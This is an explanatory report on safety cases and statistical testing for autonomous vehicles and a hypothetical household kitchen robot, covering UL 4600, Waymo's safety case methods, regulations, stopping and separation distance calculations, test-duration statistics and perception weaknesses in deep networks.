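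Developers cannot leave a topic out of the safety case simply by declaring it outside the operational design domain. UL (2023) gives the example of a developer who excludes snow. Unforecast snow may still fall during a trip, so the safety case has to show that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane. It also needs evidence that snow is rare enough where the vehicle operates for the occasional stop in a lane to be an acceptable risk.

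The maker of the kitchen robot might likewise restrict the faster mode to homes without small children. A visiting grandchild would then take the robot outside its permitted conditions, as unforecast snow can for an automated vehicle. The maker would have to show either that the robot detects the child and slows down or that such visits are rare, and in many homes they are not rare.

UL 4600 differs from the ISO standards in two further ways. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that carmakers usually examine one hazard at a time and call the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 highly recommends adding the risks together. A robot with 200 hazards that each cause harm once in 10 million hours would cause harm once in 50,000 hours. UL 4600 also counts more kinds of harm, including damage to property and injury to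 animals, so the maker of a household robot would have to consider harm to pets.

### Assessment, and indicators after release

The development team assesses its own case before an independent assessor reviews it. Koopman, in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), describes the independent review as mainly an audit of whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor may be an employee of the developer, although he encourages companies to hire an outside firm. The developer receives no certificate and need not publish anything. The assessor's report states how far the case meets the standard without disclosing the case.

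UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep testing the argument after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the kitchen robot touches an undetected person less than once in 100,000 hours. The maker could count contacts that the arm's force sensors register while the cameras detect nobody in the room. If the count exceeds the threshold, the claim is false, and the maker has to repair the robot or the argument, even if nobody was hurt. The number of tables cleared would not be a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

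### Sensing, perception and machine learning

Section 8 of UL 4600 covers the functions that make a vehicle autonomous. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) examined a December 2019 draft that was nearly identical to the first edition. In that draft, the section lists claims about sensing, perception and machine learning that the manufacturer must support, but lets the manufacturer choose the tests. One claim is that perception performs acceptably. The evidence for it must include at least the false negative rate (objects present but missed) and the false positive rate (objects reported but absent).

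A false negative rate for the kitchen robot means little unless the maker says what it is a rate of. Suppose the software checks ten images a second and misses people in 1 percent of images. If the misses are unrelated, the chance of missing the same person for a full second is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is negligible. But the misses might all be images of people lying on the floor, in which case the software would miss such a person for as long as they lay there.

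A perception system with a low false negative rate can still make other errors. Hoss and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about whether an object exists, about its state, such as its speed, and about its class. The false negative rate covers only the first. If a robot detects a toddler but places the child a meter too far away, or mistakes the child for a chair, the error does not count as a false negative, and the robot may still speed up.

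For machine learning, UL 4600 covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training and test data, and of imprecise simulators. Hoss and colleagues found no common method for testing perception in the real world, and judged the problem unsolved. Any such test needs an independent record of what was really there. Engineers can create one in a laboratory by placing dummies at measured positions, but in a family kitchen someone would have to install a second, better set of sensors to identify people the robot had missed.

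### Does it cover a household robot?

The scope of the first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) described a general framework for autonomous systems "using light autonomous road vehicles as a concrete example". UL expected many of the standard's prompts to apply to other kinds of autonomous system. The current scope covers "vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode". UL changed the scope in either 2022 or 2023, but catalog entries disagree about which wording the 2022 edition used.

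Despite the narrower wording, UL describes the standard as covering "fully autonomous systems that move", with uses in mining, agriculture and maintenance, and expects later standards to adapt it for particular products. The current scope leaves a machine's specific function, such as cleaning surfaces, to those product standards.

A robot maker could follow UL 4600 voluntarily, but the standard omits important topics. It treats pinch points, where a moving part can trap a finger, as a mechanical matter outside its scope, although an arm with several joints has many of them. It also excludes the question of whether a remote human operator makes the system safe, so a maker whose staff take over by video link when the robot gets stuck would need another basis for that part of its safety case.

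### What driverless operators have published

Uber's self-driving unit released a safety case framework in July 2019, before UL 4600 was finished. Its top claim was that the company's vehicles were sufficiently safe to be on public roads. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published a framework in 2021 with a similar top claim. The five claims under it cover driving well in normal operation, staying safe when something fails, continuous improvement, resilience to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company's trustworthiness. ULSE, the UL organization now responsible for the standard, cites Aurora and Waymo as companies that refer to UL 4600.

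The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo divides hazards into those from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behavior and the running of the service, such as remote assistance. It writes its claims in tables in ordinary language. Favarò and colleagues call their 2023 account "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it does not include the safety case.

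Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, add twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. The criteria for hazard analysis, testing and driving behavior include none for perception by name. Perception enters the argument by three routes:

- Engineers look for functional insufficiencies in each subsystem and component, estimate the risk and fix those that exceed a target.
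- They write requirements for the system and verify them. They assess the risk of any requirement that has not passed.
- They judge how the whole car drives. In one criterion, Waymo compares the car in simulated or staged conflicts with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. In another, it predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares the result with a human benchmark.

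The third route avoids having to decide how accurate perception must be. If the car avoids collisions better than an attentive human, its perception was presumably good enough for those encounters. This inference holds only if the test includes perception. A simulator that gives the planning software a ready-made list of objects doesn't test whether the cameras would have found the pedestrian. This route is also hard to transfer to a kitchen, where there is no established human benchmark for an arm that reaches past people.

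*The missing link* (2021) addresses the step that the behavioral route skips, which is connecting safety requirements for the whole vehicle to the measured performance of its perception component. It notes that published safety cases lacked an argument for this connection, and it proposes a template that traces each dangerous outcome back to particular perception errors. The kitchen robot would need the same kind of argument to connect a requirement such as "injures someone less than once in so many hours" to a measurement such as "misses people in so many images".

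Waymo's 2025 paper contains no targets or benchmark figures. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on those later, after deciding which measures to use. Waymo (2025) also wrote in a post that companies had not agreed on how to build the case for deployment. These documents therefore let an outsider check whether Waymo asks sensible questions, but not check the answers.

### Laws that require a safety case

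Most legal requirements to produce a safety case for driverless vehicles are still proposals. In the United States, federal law requires vehicles on public roads to be free of unreasonable risk, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In 2021 Waymo suggested that regulators start by having manufacturers certify a detailed safety case. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program in which independent assessors would review applicants' safety cases. That May, Koopman discussed in his newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, how to make UL 4600 objective and repeatable enough for regulators to use.

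In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission recommended in 2022 that developers submit a safety case to obtain authorization. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created an authorization scheme and requires that a vehicle be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act leaves the details of the required evidence to later regulations. The government has aimed to have the scheme fully in force in the second half of 2027.

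Drafts of the pending UN regulation on automated driving systems require manufacturers to present a safety case and have a safety management system, which authorities would audit. The United States is not a party to the treaty underlying the regulation. None of these measures is written for household robots.

### Three objections and the replies

The developer writes its own safety case and chooses what to include. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that this invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect favorable evidence. Favarò and colleagues cite her concern and reply that publishing the method lets others find faults in it. That helps with the method, but it does not reveal unfavorable test results left out of the safety case.

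UL 4600 partly remedies this through prompts that force developers to discuss awkward topics and through an independent assessor. But an assessor who mainly audits completeness may not notice a weak inference, and may be employed by the developer. Koopman and Widen add that UL 4600 defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, so whoever writes the safety case also chooses the standard they have to meet.

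Confidence in a safety case is also hard to express as a number. If a case rests on 20 independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one is false. Doubt about a single claim can matter more than the failure rate it states. Suppose the maker is 95 percent sure that the robot misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000, and that the true rate is 1 in 100 if the maker is wrong. The chance of missing the next person is then up to about 6 in 10,000, six times the claimed rate, and most of that comes from the 5 percent chance that the maker is wrong.

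*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) computes the probability that a system has a required property, using an autonomous aircraft as its example. Favarò and colleagues think the risk of a whole robotaxi service can't yet be expressed as a single total. They combine many quantitative and qualitative signals and leave people to make the final judgment. This is more honest than inventing a percentage, but two careful reviewers could reach different decisions from the same signals.

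The last objection is that a safety case cannot address a problem that nobody has identified. A safety case built around crashes might well have omitted the possibility that a robotaxi stops to avoid a crash and, in doing so, blocks a fire engine. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Waymo's criteria now include one for improper stops and stranded vehicles. UL concedes that its prompt lists are not exhaustive and that meeting its requirements may not be sufficient.

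Waymo also tracks how quickly it discovers new scenarios with high potential for injury, which helps it judge how many remain unknown.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

In 2020, Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI proposed a stricter kind of safety case called Assurance 2.0. It centers on defeaters, which are written reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not hold. Reviewers add each defeater to the tree beside the claim it applies to. The developer must then refute it with further argument and evidence, change the system, or record it as a remaining doubt and justify accepting it.

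In the small tree above, "the hand may be holding a knife" is a defeater. Even if the speed calculation and the force measurements are correct, the conclusion may not follow from them. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. A reviewer who applies that test to claim 1 has to ask what else could make a slow hand dangerous, and is likely to think of the knife.

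They also ask how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose testers place a dummy in steam at the stove 100 times, and the robot detects it every time. If the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result is 90 percent. If it is 1 in 20, the chance is 0.6 percent. The result is therefore about 150 times as likely at the lower miss rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate over the higher one.

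By the same test, the robot's own logs are not evidence for the claim, because they don't record the people it failed to detect.

Developers using Assurance 2.0 still write most of the safety case themselves, and someone still has to think of each defeater. But once someone raises a doubt, it stays visible until someone answers it. The final version of an ordinary safety case may show no trace of objections that the team discussed and dropped. Assurance 2.0 works best when the reviewers who look for defeaters have no stake in the release.

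### The top of a case for the faster mode

The top claim for the kitchen robot's faster mode would be that it adds no unreasonable risk to people in homes within the operational design domain. The table lists the main subclaims. "Missing" means that neither the standards nor the operators' published safety cases supply the evidence, and the maker could not produce it in its own laboratory alone.

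| Claim | Evidence it needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The maker has set a defensible level of acceptable added risk | A comparison, such as injuries in kitchens without the robot, that people outside the company accept | Missing |
| 2. The hand obeys whichever limit is in force | Failure-rate calculation and fault tests | Obtainable by established methods |
| 3. Perception misses people near the arm less often than a stated rate | Counts from many homes, with an independent record of who was there | Missing |
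| 4. When the main perception misses someone, a second check usually catches them | A measured rate at which both fail together | Missing |
| 5. Once perception reports a person, the hand slows before it can reach them | Measured reaction and braking times | Obtainable in a laboratory |
| 6. The robot stays slow when conditions fall outside its domain | Trials with visiting children, moved furniture and unusual clothing | Missing |
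| 7. Contact at 1.0 meters per second rarely causes serious injury | Force tests on adult and child dummies, with typical objects in the hand | Partly obtainable, but depends on what the robot carries |
| 8. The maker will find out about missed people after release | An indicator that does not rely on the cameras that missed them | Missing |

Claims 2 and 5 are the ones engineers know how to support, and they would hold even if the cameras never detected anyone. The case for the faster mode depends mostly on claim 3. It would depend less on claim 3 if there were a strong result on claim 7, because a person the cameras missed would then suffer only a mild knock. That result is unlikely when a robot hand is carrying a full saucepan at four times the default speed.

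The maker could also restructure the argument so that the robot used its faster mode only while a switch showed that the kitchen door was closed and a safety-rated presence sensor showed that the room was empty. Claims 3 and 4 would then depend mostly on rated components instead of learned perception, and the maker could calculate those components' failure rates in the same way as the speed monitor's. The robot would be fast only in an empty, closed kitchen, which is less than the maker wanted, but the maker could support this narrower claim with evidence it knows how to collect.

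## Calculations of safe speed and of the testing needed

Engineers can use basic physics to support one claim in the kitchen robot's safety case, that the hand will slow before it can reach a person the robot has detected. The same physics gives the highest safe speed for a car whose sensors work to a known distance. Neither calculation covers people whom the perception system misses. For them, the maker has to estimate how often misses happen and run enough tests to support the estimate, which is much harder.

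### Stopping distance and detection range

A car keeps its full speed while its software detects a pedestrian and the brakes take hold. It then slows to a stop. The total distance is

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

where braking is the rate at which the car loses speed. Take a car at 13.4 meters per second (48 km/h, or 30 miles per hour) with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 meters per second squared. It covers 6.7 meters before it begins to slow and 18 meters while braking, about 25 meters in all. If its sensors reliably detect a pedestrian at 25 meters, it can stop for one who is standing in its lane.

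Engineers can also use the formula to calculate a safe speed from a detection range. If fog cuts the range from 25 meters to 12.5, the car has to slow from 13.4 meters per second to about 9. If it stays at 13.4 and first detects the pedestrian at 15 meters, it hits them at 9.8 meters per second (35 km/h). A wet road that halves the car's deceleration increases the stopping distance at 13.4 meters per second from 25 meters to 43.

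The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes this relationship a condition for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car without supervision on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The manufacturer declares a forward detection range, the distance at which the sensors reliably recognize a target, with an allowance for wear over the vehicle's life. That range limits the top speed the manufacturer may declare. The right-hand column of the table applies the formula above with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.

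| Declared top speed (km/h) | Minimum detection range (m) | Stopping distance by the formula (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 36 |
| 70 | 50 | 48 |
| 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 90 | 91 |
| 110 | 110 | 109 |
| 120 | 130 | 128 |
| 130 | 150 | 148 |

The regulation states that its table assumes braking at 5 meters per second squared, but it gives no reaction time. Assuming a reaction time of half a second gives distances within 3 meters of those in the table at 70 km/h and above. The original version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 manufacturers have been able to declare a maximum speed of up to 130 km/h, provided that the car can change lanes on its own to reach a safer stopping place.

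A testing body measures the detection range on a track to check the manufacturer's figure. The system also has to check itself. After a start, for example, it must have detected at least one object at the declared range or beyond. When rain shortens the range or ice weakens the braking, it has to lower its maximum speed. The United Nations also requires the car, at up to 60 km/h, to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace, even where pedestrians should not be. Above that speed, the car only has to reduce the potential for a collision.

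The rule for changing lanes is the most useful one for a robot maker. If the sensors find no vehicle approaching from behind in the next lane, the system must assume that one is just beyond its rearward range, approaching at 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. The equivalent for the kitchen robot is the restriction suggested earlier for the toddler behind the island, under which the robot treats any hiding place near its arm as occupied. That restriction wouldn't protect a person in full view whom the network fails to detect.

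### The distance a robot needs

In the formula for the car, the pedestrian is standing still in the car's path. The kitchen robot's hand moves so slowly that the person may cover more of the distance between them than the hand does, so the maker has to include the person's movement toward the hand.

Industrial engineers use ISO 13855 to calculate how far from a machine to place light curtains, scanners and other safeguards. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety controls, the distance in the 2024 edition is the sum of how far a person moves before the machine stops, how far the machine moves in that time, and allowances for reach and measurement error. The standard assumes that people walk at 1.6 meters per second and reach with their arms at 2.0. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than half a meter, engineers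 may use the walking speed instead.

Suppose the kitchen robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 meters per second squared. Without supplements, the separation is as follows.

| | Hand at 1.0 m/s | Hand at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 0.80 s | 0.43 s |
| Distance the person walks | 1.28 m | 0.68 m |
| Distance the hand moves | 0.55 m | 0.09 m |
| Separation needed | 1.83 m | 0.77 m |

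Most of the distance in both columns comes from the person's movement, so better brakes would have a limited effect. Slowing the hand to 0.25 meters per second instead of stopping it also helps little, because that still takes 1.61 meters. A 1-meter threshold for treating people as nearby, as in one of the kitchen scenarios above, would be far too short.

A separation of 1.83 meters is large in a home. In a kitchen measuring 3 by 4 meters, with the robot's hand in the middle, only people close to the two end walls or in the corners would be far enough away, so the robot could use its faster mode only when the kitchen was nearly empty.

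Children could need even more room. ISO states that the 2024 edition covers people aged 14 and older and excludes running, jumping and falling. If a child runs at 3 meters per second, the separation needed for the faster hand grows from 1.83 to 2.95 meters. An allowance for reach would increase both distances, because a camera may locate a person by the torso when an arm is already extended toward the counter.

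The formula assumes that the system detects the person at the required distance. For an industrial safeguard, ISO defines detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece in a specified zone, so an engineer can check it by moving a rod of the right thickness around the zone and seeing whether the machine stops. For a network that recognizes people, nobody has a test piece that represents all of them, including people who are crouching, carrying laundry or half hidden by a fridge door.

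Some robot researchers use a learned detector's output in this kind of rule anyway. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, used cameras and neural networks to estimate how far away a person was. Their robot ran at full speed when the person was far off, slowed in a warning zone and stopped in an inner zone. They calculated the distance from the maximum relative speed and the delay of the whole computing chain, then added 1.5 times the braking distance. They ran the chain on two small computers in parallel, so that the protection would continue on one while the other restarted, and presented this as a path toward performance level d.

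The second computer protects against crashes and other hardware faults, but if both computers run the same network on similar images, both will miss the same person. The measured delay also applies only to people the network detects. When the network misses someone, the reaction time is as long as the miss lasts.

### Adding missed people to the model

A short model shows how much missed detections matter. Suppose the kitchen robot decides 100 times an hour whether to raise its speed limit, and that in 1 of 20 decisions someone is within the separation distance. Suppose the software misses that person 1 time in 10,000. All three figures are illustrative. The robot then speeds up beside an unseen person

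100 × 1/20 × 1/10,000 = 0.0005 times an hour,

or once in 2,000 hours. A speed monitor at performance level d fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, so the camera check goes wrong at least 500 times as often. Ten thousand robots working two hours a day would speed up beside an unseen person about 3,650 times a year.

Most of these events would end without contact, because the person would also have to move into the path of the hand. Even so, a modest improvement in the network would not close the gap. The network would have to miss no more than 1 person in 5 million to bring the rate down to once in a million hours. Adding a second, fully independent check that misses 1 person in 100 would bring the rate to once in 200,000 hours, which is still five times the limit for level d.

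The model understates the risk in one respect, because it counts only people who are nearby when the robot decides to speed up. The network must also detect anyone who walks in while the hand is already moving fast.

Taking ten images a second does little to correct a missed detection, because successive images show the same person in the same pose and light, from nearly the same angle. A network that misses the person in one image will probably miss them in the next, until the person stands up or the robot moves to a new viewpoint.

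Similar images also inflate test results. A maker who collects a million images at ten a second has about 28 hours of video. If the scene changes in a way that matters about once a minute, those images contain fewer than 1,700 separate situations. A million independent images without a miss would be good evidence for a miss rate below 1 in 300,000. With 1,700 separate situations, a test without a miss would be good evidence only for a rate below about 1 in 560.

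Persistent misses also make dangerous events cluster. The average of 0.0005 events an hour could mean one event every 2,000 hours, or it could mean that once in 200,000 hours the robot fails to see someone for a whole hour and speeds up beside them 100 times. In the second case, one person is exposed to the fast-moving hand 100 times instead of once, and a test of a few thousand hours would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

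Under one clause of UN Regulation No. 157, a single perception malfunction in a system without a failure should not lead to a hazardous event. The manufacturer has to demonstrate the measures it has taken, but the clause sets no acceptable rate of misses or required amount of testing.

### From an acceptance criterion to hours of testing

An annex to ISO 21448 shows how a developer can calculate a test distance from an acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues set out the derivation, which uses the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that occur at random at a steady average rate.

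If events happen at a rate A and the test lasts T, the expected number of events is A × T, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−A × T). The developer chooses T so that a system exactly at the limit would have only a small chance, α, of getting through the test without an event. This gives

T = −ln(α) ÷ A.

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 3.0, so the event-free test must last three times the shortest average interval between events that the criterion allows. To show that the kitchen robot speeds up beside an unseen person less than once in a million hours, the maker needs 3 million hours without such an event. A thousand robots working 8 hours a day would take 375 days.

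If each robot uses its faster mode only a tenth of the time, the same fleet needs ten times as long, a little over ten years, to collect 3 million hours in that mode. A maker could instead count all hours of operation and finish in 375 days, but the criterion would then let the robot fail ten times as often per hour of fast movement. Anyone judging a claim of "less than one per million hours" should therefore check which hours it counts.

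The confidence figure means that a robot worse than the limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time, not that a robot that has passed is 95 percent likely to meet the limit. A good robot can also easily fail the test. One twice as safe as the limit requires has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million hours without an event, and one ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance.

A developer can plan for this by deciding in advance to allow some events, but the test must then be longer. The figures below use the same criterion and 95 percent confidence.

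| Events allowed | Hours needed | Days for 1,000 robots at 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 375 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 593 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 787 |

The maker has to choose the row before the test begins. If it plans for no events but allows itself to extend the test to 4.7 million hours after seeing one, a robot exactly at the limit would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. If the maker sticks to that plan, an event ends the test, and it may have to change the robot and start again from zero.

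ISO does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO's example uses 67 percent and that 99 percent would take 4.6 times as much driving. But the factor of 4.6 is right if the starting point is 63 percent, which is the confidence a developer gets from an event-free test that lasts exactly as long as the allowed average interval between events.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, made this arithmetic widely known for cars. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would have had to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety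 by test driving alone before release. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million driverless miles, a total of the same order, but it drove most of them in service and over many versions of its software.

### What the Poisson model takes for granted

The model assumes that events are independent, that two never happen at the same moment, and that the expected number of events is proportional to the length of the test. It also assumes that the test resembles real use. All of these assumptions are hard to justify in homes.

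How often a robot misses a person depends on the home. Suppose that in 1 home in 500 the layout and lighting make the robot miss someone regularly. A test in 1,000 homes has an 86 percent chance of including at least one such home, but a test in 100 homes has only an 18 percent chance, however many hours the robots run. The maker therefore learns more by adding homes than by adding hours in the same homes. The formula for T counts only hours, so it treats 3 million hours in 100 homes as equal to 3 million hours in 1,000 homes.

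Software updates invalidate the assumption of a steady rate. A retrained network may miss different people, and test hours on the old version would then be weak evidence about the new one. A company that updates its robots every three months would never finish a 375-day test on a single version.

The test also exposes people to the danger it is meant to measure. Over 3 million hours, a robot that fails exactly as often as the limit allows would on average speed up three times beside a person it had not detected. The hours count as event-free only if something other than the robot's own cameras would have recorded such an event.

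The car industry has the same difficulty at higher levels of automation. Betschinske and colleagues report that a draft ISO document on automated driving suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive themselves and can hand control back to a driver as for current driver assistance. If developers calculated the distance with the formula instead, it would be too long for any company to drive.

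### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and found that none can fully replace field tests. For each method, they asked whether engineers can calculate how much testing it saves, what could make the result invalid, which steps are still missing and how much access to the system's internals it needs. They describe their ratings as subjective. The finding deserves some weight because it goes against the interests of the car supplier Continental, which funded the work and would benefit from shorter tests.

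One method estimates how often the hazardous behavior occurs separately from how often it causes harm. Suppose that when the hand speeds up beside an unseen person, the person moves into its path 1 time in 10, cannot get out of the way in half of those cases, and is seriously injured in 1 contact in 5. One such event in 100 would then cause a serious injury. A maker who accepts one serious injury in a million hours could therefore accept one event in 10,000 hours. Showing that the robots meet this limit takes 30,000 event-free hours, which 1,000 robots could complete in less than four days. With the miss rate assumed above, those robots would produce about 15 events in that time, so the maker would soon know that the network was not good enough.

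The calculation then depends on the accuracy of the three fractions. A maker who estimates 1 injury per 100 events when the true rate is 1 in 10 will accept ten times as many injuries as intended. The fractions also change with the machine, since a faster robot hand leaves a person less time to step back.

Engineers can break down the hazardous behavior itself in the same way. The kitchen robot meets someone within the separation distance five times an hour, so one event in 10,000 hours corresponds to one miss in 50,000 encounters. The maker can show that rate with 150,000 separate encounters without a miss. Home use would take 30,000 hours to produce that many encounters, but a laboratory that moves a dummy to a new position every 30 seconds would need only 1,250. The laboratory test can replace testing in homes only if the dummies are as hard to detect as people in real kitchens. The maker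 also has to measure how often encounters happen at home. If it establishes the miss rate and the encounter rate with 97.5 percent confidence each, it has at least 95 percent confidence in their product, the number of misses per hour.

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed the most, but the reduction depends on the detectors failing independently. If two detectors do, each can miss up to 1 person in about 220 and both together will miss only 1 in 50,000, so about 670 encounters without a miss would be enough to test each. If they instead share a blind spot, such as a person under a blanket, that comes up once in 1,000 encounters, the joint miss rate is at least 50 times too high, and a test of 670 encounters has about an even chance of never including the blind spot.

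Statisticians can allow for partly shared errors. Suppose three sensors each miss 1 person in 100, and a majority vote decides whether someone is there. If the sensors' errors are independent, the vote misses 3 people in 10,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, it misses about 29 in 10,000 under the beta-binomial model that Betschinske and colleagues discuss. This calculation requires measuring the correlation, which takes many encounters in which at least one sensor fails.

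Three other methods change only the statistics. The first is to demand less confidence, which shortens the test without making the robot any safer. Betschinske and colleagues found no published proposal to do this. The second is sequential testing, developed by Abraham Wald, which lets engineers check the evidence continuously and stop when it is strong enough to accept or reject the system. It is useful after an event, because the developer does not have to start again. It rarely shortens the test in the best case, because at 99 percent confidence a shorter minimum test would mean rejecting even a good system more than 92 percent of the time.

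Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which describes the developer's beliefs before the test. With a flat prior, which favors no particular event rate, the kitchen robot still needs 3 million hours of testing. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to rates near zero, cuts this to 1.9 million hours, or 240 days, even though the robot is the same. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until the field agrees on how to include earlier knowledge, because small software changes can make experience with an older product misleading.

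Developers can also learn more from each hour of testing. They can test mostly in difficult conditions, such as dinnertime in homes with small children, and then correct for having over-sampled them. Betschinske and colleagues found no published case of this method being used to calculate a reduction in road testing. Another method, extreme value analysis, estimates the rate of collisions from near misses. In studies of ordinary driving, it gave crash rates consistent with traffic statistics while using much less driving data, but the results depend heavily on how the analyst measures nearness. The method may also work poorly in kitchens, because a network that doesn't detect a person at all may not produce the near misses that late braking does before the robot's hand hits someone.

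The remaining two methods move testing off the road. Engineers already replay recorded sensor data through new software, and a robot maker could do the same to check whether a retrained network still detects the people in old recordings. The recordings become much less useful if the maker changes a camera or moves it to another part of the robot, since that can change what the network detects.

In scenario-based testing, engineers estimate how often each kind of situation occurs per hour, simulate the system's response and add up the expected failures. Researchers broadly favor this approach for automated driving, but they have not agreed on how complete a set of scenarios must be. Even when two tested cases differ only slightly, a situation between them can produce a failure that neither test showed. The frequencies must come from recordings of real use. A robot maker with no recordings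 from homes cannot estimate how often someone lies on a kitchen floor, so it cannot calculate how much failing to detect that person adds to the expected failures.

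## Controlled tests of learned perception in cars and robots

On a test track, engineers can count every missed detection, because the pedestrian is a dummy that follows a programmed path. They can also repeat an encounter with only one thing changed, such as the dummy's clothes, and attribute a consistent difference to that change. But the engineers choose the encounters. A car that hits the dummy in 40 percent of runs would hit a smaller share of real pedestrians, because few of them step into its path at the worst moment on an unlit road.

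### Why a deep network misses things

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), by engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, lists 14 weaknesses to look for in such tests. The paper defines these "safety concerns" as sources of functional insufficiencies in a network and groups them by origin: the open world in which the car drives, the data, the network itself, and the way developers evaluate it. The origin determines the remedy. Adding ordinary images to the training data will help a network that was never trained on a certain design of stop sign, but it won't help if someone has stuck a patch on the sign with a pattern that fools the network.

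One concern is that a detector will encounter inputs unlike its training data. Many detection datasets contain no electric scooters because their builders did not foresee them, so a detector trained on these datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. This mistake matters because a scooter moves several times faster than a person on foot. Camera images also shift after training as fashions and seasons change and sensors age. A household robot might encounter a new high chair or a baby who has started to crawl.

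Brittleness means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. In one experiment that Abrecht and colleagues cite, researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey, and the network then detected a person. In video, a brittle detector may find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, although the scene has hardly changed. Tracking software can fill a short gap by carrying the object over from the last frame.

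A network's confidence can also mislead. Many detectors produce softmax scores, which divide a total of 1 among a fixed list of classes. If the list contains only "adult", "chair" and "fridge", the network must assign a child in a cardboard costume to one of them, and might give "chair" a score of 0.9. Abrecht and colleagues explain that such scores are not probabilities of being right. Developers can calibrate them, so that answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90 percent of the time, but the calibration degrades on inputs unlike the training data. A robot that slows down when its confidence drops may therefore fail to slow down in scenes its developers did not anticipate.

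Labels and scores may also not reflect what matters for safety. If the labelers of a test image overlooked a person behind a door, a network that misses that person is scored as correct. Standard training and test scores also penalize all confusions alike, although mistaking a person for road is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. Suppose a kitchen test set shows 1,000 people, 50 of them within reach of the robot's arm. A network that detects all 950 people out of reach but misses 25 of the 50 within reach scores 97.5 percent.

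Abrecht and colleagues give no rates for any of this, but testers can use their list to choose what to vary. Track tests have since measured the effects of varying some of these factors.

### Emergency braking with a pedestrian dummy

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking stops a car when its sensors, often cameras and radar, detect a person in its path and the driver does not react. The driver remains in charge, so this is not an automated driving system, but the car's response still depends on perception. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organization AAA, is the most detailed recent test. AAA drove four production cars at 40 km/h toward an adult-sized dummy that crossed the road at walking pace. The driver lifted off the accelerator when the car gave a warning, but never braked or steered. At night, the cars used low beams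 on a road without street lighting. Each car made five runs in each condition, with the dummy in ordinary clothes and then in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear.

| Collisions avoided, out of five runs | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
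| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four cars, out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

In 2019 AAA ran the same night test, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, on earlier versions of the same models. None of them avoided the dummy or gave a warning in any of 16 runs. The newer versions avoided it in 12 of 20 runs, which is a real improvement, since all four models now avoid the dummy at least some of the time.

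The most worrying result came from the Accord. At night, it responded to the dummy in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes, but it did not warn or brake in any run when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing. The total barely reflects this, since the number of collisions avoided at night rose from 12 to 13 with the high-visibility clothing. Five runs are weak evidence, however. If the clothing had no effect, chance would still produce a split that lopsided about 8 percent of the time.

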